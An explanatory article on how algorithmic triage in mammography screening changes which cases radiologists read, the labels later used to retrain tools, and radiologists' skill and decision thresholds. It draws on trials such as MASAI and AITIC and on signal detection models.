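# How algorithmic triage shapes the cases professionals see, the data tools learn from, and professional skill

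## How sorting cases affects both records and practice

Algorithmic triage means using a model's score to decide which cases a person examines, in what order, or how closely. Hospitals apply it to scans, courts to defendants awaiting trial, and child-welfare agencies to reports of abuse and neglect. The usual reason is workload. In breast screening, for instance, more than 99% of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on normal images.

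Suppose a screening programme has software score every mammogram first. The software clears low-scoring images as normal without anyone looking at them, and radiologists read the rest and decide which women to recall for further tests. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, estimated how this would work at one American centre. They took 114,229 mammograms from 2006 to 2023 that radiologists had already read in the ordinary way, and scored them with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. With a cut-off score of 0.20, the software would have cleared 85,220 mammograms and left 29,009 for radiologists, cutting their workload by about 75%. There were 223 cancers among the cleared mammograms and 641 among the rest. Radiologists had caught 141 of those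 223 cancers and missed 82. They had also recalled 5,803 women whose mammograms the software would have cleared and who turned out not to have cancer, so clearing would have spared these women the extra tests. This was a simulation on old images, and Bernstein and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration rather than as advice on where to put the cut-off.

When a radiologist reads a mammogram, she makes a decision about a patient, and she also gets a little practice and leaves a record. If she recalls the patient, further tests and sometimes a biopsy follow, and the result may later be used to train another model. Software that cleared three-quarters of the mammograms would change all of this. For 85,220 women, the software's score would replace the radiologist's decision. None of them would be sent for a biopsy because of the image, so a cancer among them would enter the record only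 if it were found some other way. The radiologist would get less practice, especially with normal images, and would see one cancer in every 45 mammograms instead of one in every 132.

### Some statistical terms

Mirai's developers trained it on earlier records, hundreds of thousands of mammograms linked to patients' cancer outcomes, according to UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026). The terms below recur throughout, and most of the examples come from the same mammograms.

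| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The recorded answer for a case, from which developers train a model or against which they test it | "Cancer" if a biopsy confirmed it within 12 months of the mammogram; "no cancer" if 12 months of follow-up passed without a diagnosis |
| Prevalence | The share of cases in a given pile that truly have the condition | 0.76% of all the mammograms, 2.2% of the kept pile, 0.26% of the cleared pile |
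| Sensitivity | The share of true positives that a reader or tool finds | Mirai's score kept 641 of the 864 cancers: 74% |
| Specificity | The share of true negatives that a reader or tool correctly passes | Mirai's score cleared 84,997 of the 113,365 cancer-free mammograms: 75% |
| Training | Fitting a model to labelled cases | Developers fit a model to old mammograms and the diagnoses that followed them |
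| Retraining | Fitting the model again, usually on newer cases | A hospital refits its tool on the mammograms of the three years since it installed it |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a person or tool sorts cases, unlike prevalence, which describes the cases themselves. The radiologists read all 114,229 mammograms without triage and recalled 716 of the 864 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 83%, with a specificity of 92%. Both figures were higher than Mirai's at this cut-off. Mirai can still save work, because a false alarm only means that a radiologist reads the mammogram. The comparison probably favors the radiologists slightly, because follow-up tests identified the cancers in women they recalled, but a cancer they missed counted only if it came to light within the year.

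### Four arrangements

People use the word "triage" for several ways of organising the work, and the ways differ in whether any case goes unseen.

The mildest form of sorting is ranking a queue. The US regulation on radiological triage software, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), lets these devices notify clinicians of urgent images but not remove cases from the reading queue or mark a place on the image. The FDA likewise describes them as providing prioritization and notification but no other results of their analysis. Maggie Chung and colleagues tried ranking in live use at an urban hospital facility for underserved patients. As HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reported, Mirai's score flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms, 100 women accepted faster care, and 94 of them got an immediate reading. The cancer detection rate was 60 per 1,000 in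 the expedited group and 2.3 per 1,000 among women with lower scores, whose mammograms stayed in the ordinary workflow. Ranking leaves no case unseen as long as someone reads the whole queue. But if an agency has staff to read 200 reports a week and 300 arrive (invented figures), the 100 lowest-ranked reports go unread, which in effect clears those cases.

Clearing cases without human reading, as in the opening example, is the only arrangement designed to keep cases from people altogether. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, tested it on 2,652 mammograms. One cut-off reduced radiologists' reading by 17% but also kept 1% of the cancers from them. A higher cut-off reduced the reading by 47% and kept 7% of the cancers from them. About a quarter of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in real screening, so the savings in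 practice would differ.

Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and the algorithm's score can be used to decide whether a case goes to one reader or two. NHS England is testing a change of this kind in a trial due to include nearly 700,000 women. *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* states that a specialist will still see every scan. When a case goes to only one reader, the programme loses the second opinion and any record of disagreement between two radiologists.

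The size of the reduction in human reading helps to tell routing from clearing. If every mammogram keeps at least one reader, the reduction cannot exceed half of the work of double reading. The GEMINI study, in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled a workflow in which AI replaced the second reader on some cases, and the workload fell by 44%. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian proposal that would cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The proposal is a form of clearing because a 70% cut means some mammograms reach no radiologist.

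The remaining arrangement shows a score or a mark beside every case. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes the public screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, which has used commercial detection software in this way since March 2021, with two radiologists still reading every examination. A judge who receives a risk score with each defendant's file is in much the same position. Professionals still see every case, but the score or mark changes where they look and what they expect to find.

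A screening programme's arrangement depends more on its workflow than on its software. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists the same version of one program, Transpara, in two different roles. In a 2023 simulation, examinations with low scores were automatically classed as negative, using a cut-off chosen to exclude about half of all examinations. In a 2024 study, both radiologists saw the score and no cut-off applied. Programmes also combine arrangements. According to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*, the software in MASAI, a large Swedish trial, sent low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two. It also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. Results from such a trial reflect the combination and can't be attributed to the routing alone.

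### Performance with the tool and without it

Much public argument about AI and skill fails to separate how well professionals perform with a tool from how well they perform unaided. The Swedish trial measured performance with the tool. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported that screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard double reading. That result is compatible with evidence of deskilling, which is a fall in unaided performance caused by using a tool. The best-known evidence comes from Polish endoscopists. Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reported that after they began using AI to spot precancerous growths, their detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

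The same article discusses a trial in which 52 software engineers did an unfamiliar coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without one averaged 67%. The engineers with the assistant had failed to learn something new, whereas the worry about the endoscopists is that they lost a skill they already had.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the distinction an exact form. They compare professionals who reach the same point in time, case $t$, with different histories. One has never had the tool. Another has it for the first time on case $t$. Another has had it on every case, including this one. The last had it on every case until now and has just lost it. If $Y$ is the average outcome for the people they decide about, the effects are

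$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{global: } \tau &= Y_{\text{always}} - Y_{\text{never}} \\
\text{immediate: } \delta &= Y_{\text{first time}} - Y_{\text{never}} \\
\text{habituation: } \Delta &= Y_{\text{always}} - Y_{\text{first time}} \\
\text{skilling: } \lambda &= Y_{\text{just lost}} - Y_{\text{never}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Therefore, $\tau = \delta + \Delta$. This sum does not include the skilling effect, so a trial could measure the global effect perfectly and provide no information about unaided skill. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist who has never used the tool finds 80 of 100 cancers. She finds 90 on her first day with it, 88 after a year of use, and 74 if the tool then breaks down. The global effect is a gain of 8 and the skilling effect is a loss of 6, so the same data could be used to claim that AI makes radiologists better or that it makes them worse.

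Few trials are designed to distinguish these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 considered at all how behaviour changes over repeated use.

AI help may also improve skill. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants who had AI help on 15 cases and then lost it reached an accuracy of 0.877 on later cases, compared with 0.778 for those who had never had it. By contrast, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. Both experiments used short runs of tasks, so they are poor guides to years of routine work.

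### Two feedback paths

A feedback loop occurs when a tool's output changes the data or the people its later performance depends on. Triage can start one loop through the data and another through the people.

Triage affects the data because people examine only some of the cases. The examined cases get labels based on a human reading and the tests that follow, while the cleared cases get weaker labels or none. If developers then retrain the tool on these records, its earlier sorting affects what it learns. Many of the 141 cancers that radiologists caught among the cases the software would have cleared are labeled correctly because a radiologist read the image. If the software had actually cleared those women, any cancer that caused no symptoms for twelve months would have been recorded as "no cancer", and a model retrained on those records would be trained on the error as if it were correct.

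Sorting changes the case mix, meaning the difficulty and type of the cases a professional sees and the share of true positives among them. That changes what she practises and expects to see, and in time it may change her unaided performance. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as a result of disuse, in which each handover to the machine may be reasonable on its own but the accumulated handovers wear the skill away. The programme still depends on that skill for the cases the tool leaves to professionals. The effects on skill and data are also connected, because a radiologist's recalls determine which women have biopsies, and the biopsy results supply many of the labels.

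Researchers have observed some of these links and inferred others. The change in case mix can be counted directly. In the mammogram simulation, cancer was nearly three times as prevalent among the mammograms kept for radiologists as among all the mammograms. It is less clear how radiologists would read the kept mammograms. They had originally missed 66 of the cancers in that group, and nobody knows how many of these they would catch with triage, so Bernstein and colleagues had to assume a rate somewhere between 10% and 70%.

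There is little evidence on how professionals perform without a tool after using it for a long time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a single contested observational study, on colonoscopy, as the field evidence that people who lose the tool do worse than before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a before-and-after comparison of this kind does not separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed over the period. The colonoscopy software also differs from triage that clears cases, because it flagged growths on the screen during the procedure and the endoscopists still examined every patient. The study therefore did not test whether professionals lose skill when software clears cases without their review.

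In breast screening, the last step of the data path, where retraining on skewed records makes the tool worse, is also an inference. A trial on Wang and Baiocchi's plan could not detect it, because the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the nearest observation. Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites and needed a new threshold because the live data differed from those in the earlier retrospective test. But the system ran without affecting anyone's care, so its own sorting cannot have caused the difference. Data also drift for other reasons, and a programme that saw its tool getting worse would have to rule those out before blaming feedback.

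## How triage changes the cases people see

To decide which cases a person should read, a triage rule has to compare the software's error with human error on each case, because the cases on which the software does worst may not be the ones where a person helps most. Suppose software errs on 30% of mammograms of very dense breasts and radiologists err on 28%, while on mammograms with old surgical scars the software errs on 10% and radiologists on 3% (invented figures). A radiologist with time for only one image should read the one with scars, because her reading cuts the expected error there by 7 percentage points, compared with 2 for the dense breast.

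### The rule in symbols

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, set this up as an optimisation problem. Let $g(x)$ be the software's error on case $x$, and let $f(x,k)$ be the human error when people spend $k$ units of effort on it, where a unit might be one doctor's reading or a minute of her time. A planner with $B$ units of effort divides the cases into a set $S$ for the software and a set $T$ for people, so as to

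$$
\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B .
$$

To make the problem manageable, they gave every case in $T$ the same effort. If there is enough effort for $c$ units on every case and the software takes a share $\alpha$ of them, each remaining case gets $c/(1-\alpha)$. With one reading available per image, for example, handing half the images to software allows two readings of each of the others. The planner then gives each case a triage score,

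$$
\tau(x) = f\!\left(x, \tfrac{c}{1-\alpha}\right) - g(x),
$$

hands the highest-scoring cases to the software, and tries different values of $\alpha$ to see which gives the lowest total error.

Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Several doctors discussed each photograph to set the reference answer. Doctors working alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time, and an algorithm that judged every photograph was wrong about 4% of the time. Triage lowered the error to about 3.5%. On roughly 5% of the photographs, doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err, and the doctors' readings saved on photographs left to the algorithm went to the cases that people kept. Triage assigned photographs using predictions of who would err on each one. The gains were much larger when the researchers used the true error rates instead,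 so poor estimates of error limited the method.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, studied the case in which people can take at most a fixed share of the work. Write $m(x)$ for the model's answer, $h$ for the human's, $y$ for the truth and $\ell$ for the loss from a wrong answer. They proved that the best policy for any given model is a simple threshold:

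$$
\text{send } x \text{ to a person if} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(m(x),y) - \ell(h,y) \mid x\,\right] > t .
$$

If there are enough staff to take every case on which people are expected to do better, $t$ is zero. With fewer staff, $t$ rises and people take only the cases where their advantage is largest.

Okati and colleagues also proved that the best model for full automation may not be the best one under triage. Suppose a model must give the same number as its answer to every case, and the true answers to four cases are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the loss is the squared error, the best single answer is 2. If a person then takes the case whose answer is 8, the model still has a squared error of 4 on each of the other three, whereas a model that always answered 0 would have no error. Training on every case can therefore make a model less accurate on the cases it keeps, because it is also fitted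 to cases it will never handle. Their method refits the model on the cases it keeps, divides the cases between the model and people again, and repeats. The resulting model isn't trained on the cases that go to people, so it could give poor second opinions on them.

Both formulations treat human error as fixed. Raghu and colleagues make it depend on the case and the effort spent on it, while Okati and colleagues draw human answers from a probability distribution that doesn't change with the triage policy. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might err differently if they saw the algorithm's prediction, but neither paper accounts for the other cases in a doctor's pile or how much practice she has had lately. The retinal doctors also never worked through a triaged pile, since the researchers took their answers from grades already on file. If sorting changes how well people read, the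 error rates that justified the division will be out of date once it is in use. For example, if radiologists' error rate on the scarred breasts rose from 3% to 11%, the rule would give those images to the software.

### Ten thousand mammograms

Screening programmes tend to use a cruder rule. The software ranks mammograms by cancer risk, and the programme clears those below a cut-off without estimating how well a radiologist would have read them.

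In a hypothetical example, 70 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer. Software clears 6,400 of the 10,000, including 3 with cancer, and radiologists read the rest.

| Pile | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 70 | 7.0 |
| Cleared by software | 6,400 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Kept for radiologists | 3,600 | 67 | 18.6 |

The starting rate is realistic for a European programme. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports a detection rate of 0.72% for the Dutch programme in 2024, although screening there misses about one in four cancers.

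Prevalence in the kept pile follows from a short formula:

$$
\text{prevalence in kept pile} = \text{overall prevalence} \times \frac{\text{share of cancers kept}}{\text{share of mammograms kept}} .
$$

Here the prevalence after clearing is $7 \times 0.957 / 0.36$, or 18.6 per 1,000. A large rise in prevalence does not mean the clearing is safe. In the Mirai simulation described earlier, prevalence rose by a slightly larger factor, yet the software cleared 26% of the cancers, compared with 4% here.

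How much practice each radiologist gets depends on what the programme does with the time triage saves. Suppose ten radiologists share the 10,000 mammograms, with one reading per mammogram, so each reads 1,000 images and sees 7 cancers. If all ten stay and share the images left after triage, each reads 360 and still sees about 7 cancers, but sees nearly two-thirds fewer normal images. If the programme cuts staff or screens more women until each radiologist is reading 1,000 images again, each sees between 18 and 19 cancers. In both cases, the normal images they read are also different from before, because the software has removed those it rated least suspicious.

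### AITIC and the cancers in the cleared pile

The closest real counterpart to this example is AITIC, a trial that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in Córdoba's public screening programme. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that 31,301 women took part and that the researchers applied two reading strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, software classed low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the others with its support. The AI strategy needed 63.6% less reading. It detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, but it also recalled 55 women per 1,000 instead of 48. It did not meet the trial's preset limit on how much worse the recall rate could be.

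According to OncoDaily's summary of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software cleared 19,917 examinations, and 11 of the women in that group had cancer, or about 0.55 per 1,000. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, so the other 241 were among the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with AI, or about 21 per 1,000. These figures are close to those in the worked example.

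The trial found the 11 cancers only because two radiologists also read every cleared examination in the standard way and recalled those women. Under routine clearing, these cancers would not have appeared in the screening records. Eleven is a minimum, because the count excludes any cancers in the cleared examinations that the radiologists missed. The trial also could not measure interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one) separately for each strategy, because a woman recalled under either strategy had further tests, and nobody could observe what would have happened to her under the other.

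Clearing an image cannot detect a cancer, so the higher detection rate must have come from the examinations that people read. According to OncoDaily's figures, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed but missed 24 that standard reading found, a net gain of 30. Of those 24, 11 were among the cleared examinations, and radiologists using AI passed the other 13 as normal. As with MASAI, the net gain reflects the combination of triage and reading support.

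Radiologists' recall rate changed more than the overall rates suggest. Every recall in the AI strategy came from the 36.4% of examinations that radiologists read, so they recalled about 15% of the women whose images they saw, compared with just under 5% for standard readers. Much of that difference is expected, because the images they read included a higher share of cancers and of normal images that look suspicious. Some of it may come from the software's advice, or from readers becoming more willing to recall when cancer is more common. The trial cannot separate these influences.

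The results also varied by type of image. About 45% of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a partly three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays. Nine of the 11 cancers in the cleared pile were in this group. The AI strategy saved slightly more reading with tomosynthesis than with ordinary mammograms, but the detection rate stayed about the same with tomosynthesis and rose with ordinary mammograms. A programme that uses only tomosynthesis therefore has less reason to expect AITIC's overall result.

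### MASAI and the number of readers

MASAI, the Swedish trial introduced earlier, used the software's score, from 1 to 10, to decide how many readers each examination had. Only examinations that scored 10 went to two readers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

This kind of routing also changes the case mix, though less than clearing does. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 mammograms in the worked example get the top score, and that they include 61 of the 70 cancers. Two radiologists read each of these 1,000 and one reads each of the other 9,000, which makes 11,000 readings instead of the 20,000 that full double reading would need. Every mammogram is still read, but 131 of the readings, or 11.9 per 1,000, are of mammograms that show a cancer, compared with 7 per 1,000 under full double reading.

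The assumed 61 cancers come to 87%. In a retrospective study of Norwegian mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to the same share of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A routine software update can therefore change who reads which mammograms, even if the programme's rules stay the same.

MASAI mainly tested whether women would have more interval cancers if most examinations had only one reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, analysed 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result showed that AI support was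 not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

The evidence is stronger for the higher sensitivity reported earlier (80.5% of cancers found, against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings than usual.

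### What the trials leave untested over several years

MASAI recruited women for about 20 months and followed them for interval cancers, but its results include no measure of the radiologists' unaided performance. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told AuntMinnie that her team was still studying how AI influences radiologists' performance (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*; despite the headline, the AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers). The team also plans to examine outcomes at the next screening round.

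AITIC is even less informative about the effects on readers. The screening unit went on reading all 31,301 examinations in the standard way, which makes the trial informative about the cleared pile but also means that the unit's radiologists, as a group, never stopped seeing low-risk images. Testing their unaided reading at the end of the trial would have revealed little about radiologists in a unit that had cleared two-thirds of its images for five years.

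These trials also produced better data than routine triage would. In AITIC, every case the software cleared had a standard double reading, but those cases would not get one in a programme that adopted the AI strategy. Both trials used version 1.7 of Transpara, so neither could show the effects of retraining.

### Triage by uncertainty

Programmes can also sort cases by how uncertain the software's result is. A mammogram with a very high risk score may be easy to read, in which case a radiologist may add little. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a reading strategy that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands built on this idea. Their software produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. When uncertainty was low, the software alone determined whether a woman got a normal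 result or was recalled for a suspicious finding. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms.

The researchers simulated this on 41,469 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018, using half of them to set the thresholds and the other half to test the strategy. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. Recalls would have fallen from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000, and detected cancers from 6.7 to 6.6. The software alone would have made the decision for 19% of the women recalled.

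The radiologists' pile looks very different from the one that triage by risk leaves them.

| | Share that people read | Cancers per 1,000 in the pile people read | Cancers per 1,000 in the pile software handled alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (risk) | 36% | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| AITIC (risk) | 36.4% | about 21 | about 0.55 |
| Verboom's strategy (uncertainty) | 61.9% | 8.6 | 9.8 |

With triage by uncertainty, cancer was about as common in the uncertain cases left for radiologists as in the rest, but the uncertain cases were harder. One measure of difficulty is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without. That chance was 96% among the certain cases and 87% among the uncertain ones. Radiologists would no longer see many of the obvious cancers or many of the obviously normal images. A larger share of their cases would come from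 younger women with dense breasts, because the software's results for these women were more often uncertain.

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists had also made more mistakes on the examinations where the software was uncertain. This weakens the argument for sending all of those examinations to people under the rule of Raghu and colleagues, which depends on how much better a person would do. Some may resemble the dense breasts in the opening example, where a radiologist's reading reduces error by only 2 points. Verboom does not claim to have found the best way to split the work. She mainly recommends that commercial software report how certain it is.

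## How case mix and machine advice change judgement

A radiologist may read the same mammogram differently when the mix of images she reads changes, or when an algorithm's score appears beside it. Both effects can begin on the first day of triage, before she has had time to lose any skill.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered, overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect with road hazards, baggage scans, skin lesions and mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

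The misses seem to have several causes. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people change how readily they report one and more quickly answer that nothing is there. Some of those quick answers are slips that people can correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. A second look might help a distracted reader find a cancer, but a reader who has come to need stronger evidence could look straight at it and still not report it.

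### Telling cases apart and deciding when to say yes

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why one reader might find more cancers than another. She may be better at telling cancers from normal images, or she may simply recall women on weaker evidence. In the usual model, each image gives the reader an impression of how suspicious it is. For normal images these impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for cancers they follow one of the same width centred on $d'$. The reader recalls the woman if the impression exceeds her threshold, $k$. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, then

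$$
\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad \text{specificity} = \Phi(k).
$$

A larger $d'$ means she tells the cases apart better. Psychologists often call $d'$ "sensitivity", but here the word has its medical meaning. Lowering $k$ raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

Most of the prevalence effect comes from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before saying yes, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, possibly because journals were more likely to publish striking results, so the average shift could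 be too high.

### Two studies of mammograms

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service. They did this slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists read about eight of these cases each, without knowing which had been added. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

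The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% of the normal cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A Swedish reader study found a larger change in false alarms. It used screening mammograms of 758 women from Karolinska University Hospital, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists who originally screened these women had recalled 61% of those with cancer, with a specificity of 98%. (That specificity matches the count in the full results, 373 of 379. The abstract gives 323, which would be 85% and would imply more recalls than the number of mammograms the original readers had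 flagged.) Three breast radiologists then reread the mammograms, with two independent readings of each and a discussion of any that either reader flagged. They were not told how common cancer was in the list. Their sensitivity was 81% and their specificity 67%, so they recalled 75 more women with cancer and 118 more without it.

The researchers thought that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally lowered their thresholds. That probably explains part of the change, but a lower threshold alone would not have changed $d'$. In the simple model above, $d'$ fell from 2.4 to 1.3, whereas in Evans and colleagues' study it rose from about 1.4 in the clinic to 1.8 in the laboratory. Unless the model fits badly, something other than prevalence must have differed in at least one of these comparisons. An obvious candidate in the Swedish study is that the original radiologists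 knew about symptoms and past biopsies, while the rereaders had neither this information nor earlier mammograms for comparison.

### Reading for a patient and reading for a study

Both studies compared readings in the clinic with readings in a test, and radiologists may have read differently in the test because no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patient is real. But a false alarm in a study doesn't put anyone through an anxious week or a biopsy. A radiologist who senses this could lower her threshold for flagging a case even if prevalence stayed the same, and the results would look much like a prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a real screening list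 had cancer.

Studies that directly compare clinical and test reading have produced different results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they reread mammograms in a laboratory. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between the two settings for ten expert readers, though sensitivity tended to be higher in the test. They suggest that readers in earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had computer aids or extra images that were missing from the test. Their own test sets contained up to 20 women with cancer in every 200, so their study too changed prevalence along with the setting.

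Feedback is another difference between experiments and practice. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. Radiologists don't get this immediate feedback, and may wait years to learn that they missed a cancer. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups were more reluctant to call a cell cancerous if they had feedback, but their thresholds didn't shift significantly without it. In some other tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen the rare category to include more items. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how far radiologists' thresholds would move.

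### The kept pile and the cleared pile

Even a reader who made no mistakes about probability would change her threshold after triage. If cancer has prevalence $p$, and a false alarm costs $r$ times as much as a missed cancer, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

$$
k^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left( \frac{1-p}{p}\, r \right).
$$

As cancer becomes more common, $k^*$ falls, because a suspicious mark is more likely to be real. The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms. Its figures are illustrative and assume a radiologist with a $d'$ of 2.5 who starts with a specificity of 95%, adjusts perfectly to each pile, and finds cancers equally hard to see in each.

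| Images she reads | Cancers per 1,000 | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.64 | 80% | 95% |
| The 3,600 kept for people | 18.6 | 1.25 | 89% | 89% |
| The 6,400 cleared, as a check | 0.5 | 2.73 | 41% | 99.7% |

In the kept pile she would find about 60 of the 67 cancers, instead of the 54 she would find at her old threshold. False alarms in that pile would roughly double, from 177 to 374. If the programme asked her to check all the cleared mammograms, she would find on average 1.2 of the 3 cancers instead of 2.4. The programme might wrongly take comfort from finding so few cancers, because the low count would be partly due to her higher threshold.

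Real thresholds may move less. Triage in this example raises prevalence in the kept pile from 0.7% to 1.9%, a factor of 2.7, and Evans and colleagues judged that a slightly larger proportional rise in their clinic was unlikely to affect readers. Most experiments compare sets in which 2% to 5% of images contain targets with sets in which about half do. Across these experiments, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold grew roughly in line with the percentage-point gap between the two rates. On that pattern, the rise in this example would hardly matter. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) supports a different pattern, in which detection depends on the logarithm of how often a target appears, so proportional changes would matter even at very low rates.

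That research used a screening game in which players looked for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Cancer in the cleared pile would be rarer still, at about one in 2,100 images (0.05%). The game's figures do not predict a miss rate for radiologists, because the players were not reading scans and the figures describe particular kinds of item among many. They are still a reason to doubt a human check of cleared cases until someone has measured how well it works.

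AITIC does not settle this, because the radiologists who found the 11 cancers in its cleared group were reading the full screening population, in which cancer was more than ten times as common. Radiologists who read only cleared examinations might have found fewer.

### Advice that moves the threshold

The Swedish radiologists read the mammograms again after a six-week break, this time with commercial software that classed each examination as positive or negative and marked suspicious areas.

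| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | $d'$ in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Reread in the list with 50% cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Same list, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

The software's cut-off matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it marked far fewer images as positive than these readers did. The readers moved towards the software's judgements, dropping a suspicion 168 times and adding one only 6 times across the two independent readings. Most of the dropped suspicions were about findings they had rated in the middle of a five-point scale, and about two-thirds of those women did not have cancer. The radiologists deferred to the software more often on subtle signs, such as slightly distorted tissue, than on clear ones, such as specks of calcium.

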